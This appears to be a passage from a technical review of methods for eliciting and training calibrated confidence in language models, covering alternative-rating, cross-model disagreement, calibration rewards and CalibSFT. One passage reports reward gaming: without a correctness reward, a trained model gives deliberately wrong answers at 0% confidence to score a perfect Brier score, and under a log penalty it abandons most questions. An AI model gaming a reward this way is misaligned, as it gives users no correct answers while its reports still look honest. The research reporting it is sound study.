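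The labels for such a correction are hard to obtain. In the latitude experiment, the fictitious adviser contradicted right and wrong answers alike, so a transform fitted on those trials would learn to ignore advice completely. The fitting data must come from advisers who are right as often as the prompt claims and, for real conversations, from real users, because experts and novices object to different answers. Someone also has to classify each message. The model's earlier answer is normally visible in a chat, but it is not always clear whether a user's reply is a question, a contradiction or an argument, and the reply's accuracy is seldom known.

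When the source's accuracy is known and its message contains no argument, it is simpler for a developer to keep the corrected confidence from the first turn, ignore the model's confidence from the second, and apply Bayes' rule outside the model. This loses any benefit from the model reconsidering the question, so it is a poor choice when the user has pointed out a real mistake.

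## Eliciting and training better confidence

A calibration transform can't separate answers that have the same stated confidence, so telling the right ones from the wrong ones requires a better signal. Besides steering the model's activations or presenting its answer as the user's, researchers can get this signal by asking the model about alternative answers, comparing several responses, or training the model to state better confidence estimates.

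### Rating the alternatives

Models are often confident in several incompatible answers to the same question. In the ownership experiment, confidence in the four options of an MMLU question added up to as much as 315%. This excess can be used to adjust a model's stated confidence. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in each of its answers to two questions. It gives the only serious alternative 10% on the first question, and gives two alternatives 80% and 70% on the second. Dividing by each question's total leaves the first answer at 90% but lowers the second to 0.90 / 2.40, or about 38%.

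If a question has no listed options, the model must supply the alternatives. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) generates them either with beam search, which follows several of the most probable continuations at once and requires access to token probabilities, or with a single prompt that asks for a list of candidate answers, which works with closed models. In both cases the model rates each candidate independently. The method also scores how unique each alternative is and how far it contradicts the main answer, because confidence in one phrasing of an answer, such as "the city of Paris", should not count against another, such as "Paris".

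Dividing each candidate's confidence by the total makes sense only when the total exceeds 100%. If a model gives its two candidates 30% and 10%, the right answer may not be on the list, so dividing would unjustifiably raise the first to 75%. The method also can't detect a misconception if the model rates the wrong answer at 95% and everything else near zero.

*CaliDist* (2026) instead bases confidence on how well a model withstands distractors in the prompt, including assertions. The variant with assertions uses two distractors for each possible label, so a question with four labels needs eight. This method treats the model's response to contrary claims as evidence about whether its answer is correct. The FlipFlop results suggest that such evidence can be weak, since whether a model kept its answer after being asked "Are you sure?" hardly predicted whether the answer was right. But a measured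 change in confidence contains more information than whether the answer changed.

### Errors that a model repeats

Repeated sampling measures how often a model gives an answer. If it gives a wrong answer with probability 0.98, ten samples will all contain that answer about 82% of the time. Taking a thousand samples would reduce the random error in the estimate of that probability, but wouldn't bring the estimate any closer to the probability that the answer is correct.

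Such errors aren't rare. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026), Qwen3.5 9B answered questions from medical exams. On many of them it gave the right option a probability close to zero because it consistently chose the same wrong one.

Comparing a model's answers with those of a second model can reveal some of these errors. Suppose two models are each right on 70% of four-option questions, and their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. Both are right on 49% of questions, and both choose the same wrong option on 3%, so they are right 94% of the time when they agree. If they learned the same misconceptions from the same texts, however, their agreement is much weaker evidence that the answer is right.

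### Comparing different models

*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea into a score for free-form answers. The work comes mainly from MIT, and the MIT News article *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* describes it for a general audience. The MIT Jameel Clinic lists that article under ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

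Let $s(r, r')$ be the similarity in meaning between two responses, where 1 means that they say the same thing. Let $r$ and $r'$ be responses from the model under test and $t$ a response from the comparison group. The score has two parts:

$$U_{\text{self}} = 1 - \text{average of } s(r, r'), \qquad U_{\text{other}} = \text{average of } s(r, r') - \text{average of } s(r, t)$$

A model's total uncertainty is the sum of its disagreement with itself and its additional disagreement with other models. The average of $s(r, r')$, the similarity between two of the model's own responses, cancels in this sum, so the total is 1 minus the model's average similarity to the group's responses. If a model always gives the same answer but its average similarity to the group is 0.4, its self-disagreement is 0 and its total uncertainty is 0.6.

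Hamidieh and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different company, on ten tasks. They compared ten samples from one model with two samples from each of the five. The total score had a higher average AUROC on every task. The largest gains were 0.15 on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, and 0.14 on questions about a conversation. On SimpleQA, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

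The practical benefit can be smaller than you would expect from these numbers. On HotpotQA, accuracy was 66.2% after discarding the fifth of answers with the highest self-disagreement, and 69.2% when the total score was used instead. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, accuracy fell from 75.0% to 73.0%. The method works best when a question has one right answer. Two good summaries of an article can differ a lot, so disagreement between them doesn't indicate an error. The score also needs a calibration transform to become a probability.

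The table compares the costs of these methods when a model has one question to answer.

| Method | Extra calls |
| --- | --- |
| State a number in the same response | 0 |
| State a number in a second turn | 1 |
| List five candidates, then rate each separately | 5 |
| Take ten samples from one model | 9 |
| Take two samples from each of five models | 9, of which 8 go to other models |

MIT News reports that the total score often needed fewer queries than self-consistency, although the main experiments gave both methods ten. Adding even one comparison model less than half the size of the tested model improved the AUROC. Extra calls use the most compute with reasoning models, so training the model to state a reliable confidence score the first time is an attractive alternative.

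### A reward for calibrated confidence

Reinforcement learning for reasoning models usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the squared error of the stated confidence. If $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

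$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

A right answer at 95% earns 0.9975, and a wrong one at 95% loses 0.9025. A wrong answer at 10% loses only 0.01.

To find the best confidence to state, let $p$ be the probability that the answer is right. The squared error averages $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, by the same calculation as for the Brier score, so the expected reward is

$$E[R] = p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

Only the last term depends on $q$, and it is zero when $q = p$, so the best report is the true probability of being right. With that report the expected reward is $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For example, an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if the model states 60%, but only about 0.24 if it states 95%. An answer with a 30% chance earns at most 0.09 on average.

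The reward for correctness is essential. Without it, the expected reward for honestly reporting confidence is $-p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the answer is correct. This is highest when the answer is certainly right or certainly wrong, so a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model without the correctness reward, its accuracy fell to zero while its Brier score became perfect.

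Replacing the squared error with the logarithmic penalty, another proper scoring rule, can also fail. The expected reward for an honest report is then $p + p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p)$, which is negative for any $p$ between 0 and about 0.65, so the model would do better to give a certainly wrong answer at 0% confidence, which earns 0. In a guessing game in which the model was usually uncertain, a model trained with this reward gave up on nearly every question, while one trained with the squared error still guessed and was right 34% of the time. On HotpotQA the logarithmic version did not have this problem, but it was slightly less accurate and less well calibrated.

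The derivation shows which confidence report scores highest, but training may not produce a model that gives that report. A model also can't report differences it doesn't detect. If 60% of a group of answers are right and the model can't tell which, the best it can do is state 60% for each.

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar subjects

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 modified HotpotQA questions. They removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked information it needed. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and its confidence. The table compares this model with one trained only to be correct. The third row combines the second model's answers with confidence from a separate 7B model trained to predict whether those answers are right. The last three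 columns are averages over six other question sets, which cover trivia, mathematics, common sense and graduate-level science.

| | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, second model rates | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
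| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The calibration reward nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA and barely reduced accuracy. The second model did almost as well there, so retraining the answering model has little advantage if users stay on that subject. On the other subjects, the calibration reward's main advantage over the second model was better discrimination. Its ECE on those subjects was less than half that of the correctness reward, but at 21 percentage points it was still large.

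The model with the calibration reward also had a longer prompt that told it to analyse its uncertainty, but most of the improvement came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues gave the same instructions to the model with the correctness reward, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they removed the analysis from the model with the calibration reward, its ECE rose to 0.09 and its average response fell from 249 tokens to 113.

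On HotpotQA, the calibration reward lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) much less for Qwen3 8B than for Qwen2.5. Qwen3 8B had an ECE of 0.23 with the calibration reward and 0.36 with the correctness reward. On other subjects, its ECE was 0.17 with the calibration reward and 0.29 with the correctness reward. When Qwen2.5 was trained on mathematics with the calibration reward, its ECE was 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 on other subjects, compared with 0.26 and 0.49 with the correctness reward.

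### Confidence levels that training rarely tries

Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence scores that a model states, and reasoning models seldom state low ones. Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects the training of these models.

Suppose the model chooses among confidence values $c_1, c_2, \ldots$ with probabilities $\pi_1, \pi_2, \ldots$, and each value has an expected reward $u_i$. The rate at which the expected reward $J$ changes with the logit $\eta_i$ for value $c_i$ is

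$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

How strongly training pushes a model towards a confidence value depends on how often the model already states that value. A value it almost never states gets almost no push, however good it is. Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being right and the model states either 95% or 50%. If it states 50% in half of its responses, the push towards 50% is 0.051. If it states 50% in one response out of a hundred, the push is 0.002, about 25 times weaker. With 32 responses per question, the number Damani and colleagues used, a value this rare wouldn't appear at all for 72% of questions.

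When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on mathematics with the calibration reward, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise during training. They conclude that the model only moved its confidence among a few common values, without learning to separate right answers from wrong ones. However, when tested on eight sets of mathematics questions, the trained model had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.72 for the original. The training curve is therefore weak evidence that the reward fails to improve discrimination.

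Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, teaches the model to use the whole confidence scale before reinforcement learning begins. The model answers each training question 50 times. The target confidence for each response is halfway between the share of responses that were right and the response's own score, which is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, the right ones get a target of 0.80 and the wrong ones 0.30. The average target is still 0.60, the same as the success rate. Because 61% of the raw targets were exactly 0 or 1, they then select equal numbers of examples for each target value. The model learns to state low confidence in its wrong responses but not to imitate their reasoning.

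| Qwen3 8B, trained on mathematics | ECE, mathematics | AUROC | ECE, other subjects | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Calibration reward only | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then calibration reward | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

The combination was also slightly more accurate than the calibration reward alone. Outside mathematics, CalibSFT by itself lowered ECE because the model stated lower confidence, even though it became worse at distinguishing its correct answers from its errors. Wang and colleagues also tried four other reinforcement learning methods. On subjects other than mathematics, the five methods had ECEs between 0.24 and 0.48 without CalibSFT and between 0.17 and 0.19 with it. The model's behavior before reinforcement learning thus explains much of the difference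 between methods, but something else limits all of them on unfamiliar subjects.

### What calibration training teaches

Yax and colleagues offer a possible explanation for this limit. They fine-tuned ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. A linear probe read each prediction from the model's activations rather than from a stated number. They trained the probe and the model together to predict the probability that the original model gave the right option.

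The probe's predictions had an average correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on topics that were not in the training data. The models' stated confidence before training had a correlation of only 0.04. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of training from the effect of using a probe instead of a stated number.

To find out, Yax and colleagues compared its predictions with the consistency of the model's answers. They defined consistency as

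$$1 - \frac{H}{\log M}, \qquad H = -\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i \log p_i$$

where $M$ is the number of options and $p_i$ is the probability of option $i$. It is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model always chooses the same one. A model that gives a wrong option 97% and each of three others 1% has an accuracy of 0.01 on that question but a consistency of 0.88.

Qwen3.5 9B, trained on medical questions, made predictions on new medical topics that correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). The predictions never fell below 25%, the accuracy of a random guess, even on questions the model reliably got wrong. On arithmetic, the predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

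This is probably because the arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, while the medical test covered new specialties. Models trained on arithmetic also switched to tracking consistency when they rated questions about science or medicine. Across individual questions, the predictions were closer to accuracy when similar questions had appeared in training and closer to consistency otherwise.

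Yax and colleagues compare accuracy tracking to an outside observer who has learned which topics a person knows well. That knowledge doesn't help with topics the observer has never seen the person attempt. Consistency can be estimated for any question, because it depends only on how strongly the model favours one answer. But a model can favour a false answer as strongly as a true one, so when the predictor relies on consistency outside its training subjects, it misses the same errors as repeated sampling.

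All ten models were small and answered without reasoning. The fine-tuned versions could no longer answer questions, so using this method would require two versions of the model. It is still unknown whether a confidence number stated after a chain of reasoning also reflects consistency on new subjects.

### A failed attempt and a partial rescue

If trained confidence resembles the result of repeated sampling, training could at least make the repeated sampling unnecessary. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried this with Gemma 3 4B, setting the procedure and success criteria in advance. The model answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. Cacioli converted the number of correct answers into a confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for ten, and fine-tuned the model to give its most common answer with that confidence.

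The plan excluded every question on which the most common answer was wrong, to avoid teaching the model false answers. This removed 893 questions, including nearly all those with a target of 5%. Of the remaining 1,107 questions, 963 had a target of 95%. The training data therefore contained almost no examples of low confidence, and the model learned to state 95% regardless of the question. Its AUROC on new questions fell from 0.55 to 0.51, and its accuracy fell from 57% to 50%.

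Cacioli then removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions. The AUROC rose to 0.77, compared with 0.70 for a measure based on the probabilities of the answer's first token. When Cacioli assigned the same confidence targets to questions at random, the AUROC was 0.50, so the improvement depended on matching low confidence to the right questions. This second experiment was not in the original plan and needs replication.

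The rescued model stated only two confidence levels: 95% for half of its answers, of which 77% were right, and 5% for the other half, of which 22% were right. That implies an ECE of about 0.18, which a calibration transform could mostly remove by changing the two values to 77% and 22%. Accuracy again fell to 50%. Since it fell by the same amount with and without the filter, learning false answers was probably not the main cause of the drop.

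Cacioli also set the training target by counting right answers, which requires an answer key, instead of measuring how often the samples agreed. The target was therefore not really self-consistency, which would have given ten identical wrong answers the highest confidence instead of the 5% they got. Cacioli reports an AUROC of 0.999 for the ten-sample measure, but this is nearly circular, because the measure already includes the correctness it is supposed to predict. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can teach a model to recognise some of the trivia questions it gets wrong, but it does not show that one response can replace ten samples when there is no answer key.

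### Trained models in conversation

None of these training studies shows a trained model its earlier answer in a new turn or gives it contrary advice. They report gains on single questions and do not establish that these gains carry over to a conversation.

Training might reduce the choice-supportive bias. In Damani and colleagues' method, the model states its confidence after writing its answer, and the reward penalises the model if seeing the answer inflates that confidence. But the model never has to reconsider its answer in a later turn or respond to a message that contradicts it, so the training does not penalise an excessive response to advice.

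*Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) studies how a model's earlier responses change its confidence, using follow-up questions that ask for more detail without agreeing or disagreeing. The same design could test the first effect. Running it on a model before and after calibration training would show whether the improvement lasts beyond the first turn.

*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* tested whether training a model to agree with planted wrong answers would worsen its calibration on ordinary MMLU questions. Despite the title, the expected calibration error rose by only 0.006, which is well within the range of chance. This result doesn't show how a model that is well calibrated on ordinary questions would respond to a user who disagrees.

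The calibration reward would also work in a second turn, because its derivation holds for any prompt. In the ideal observer example, contrary advice lowers an answer's chance of being right from 0.80 to 0.63. A model that keeps the answer and states 63% earns an average reward of 0.40. If it keeps the answer but states 37%, it earns 0.33, and if it switches answers and honestly states 37%, it earns 0.14. The reward therefore favours the ideal observer's response, provided that the advisers in the training data are right as often as the prompts claim. Because accuracy tracking transferred poorly to new subjects in Yax and colleagues' experiments, developers should vary both the advisers and the subjects in training, and hold back some of each for testing.
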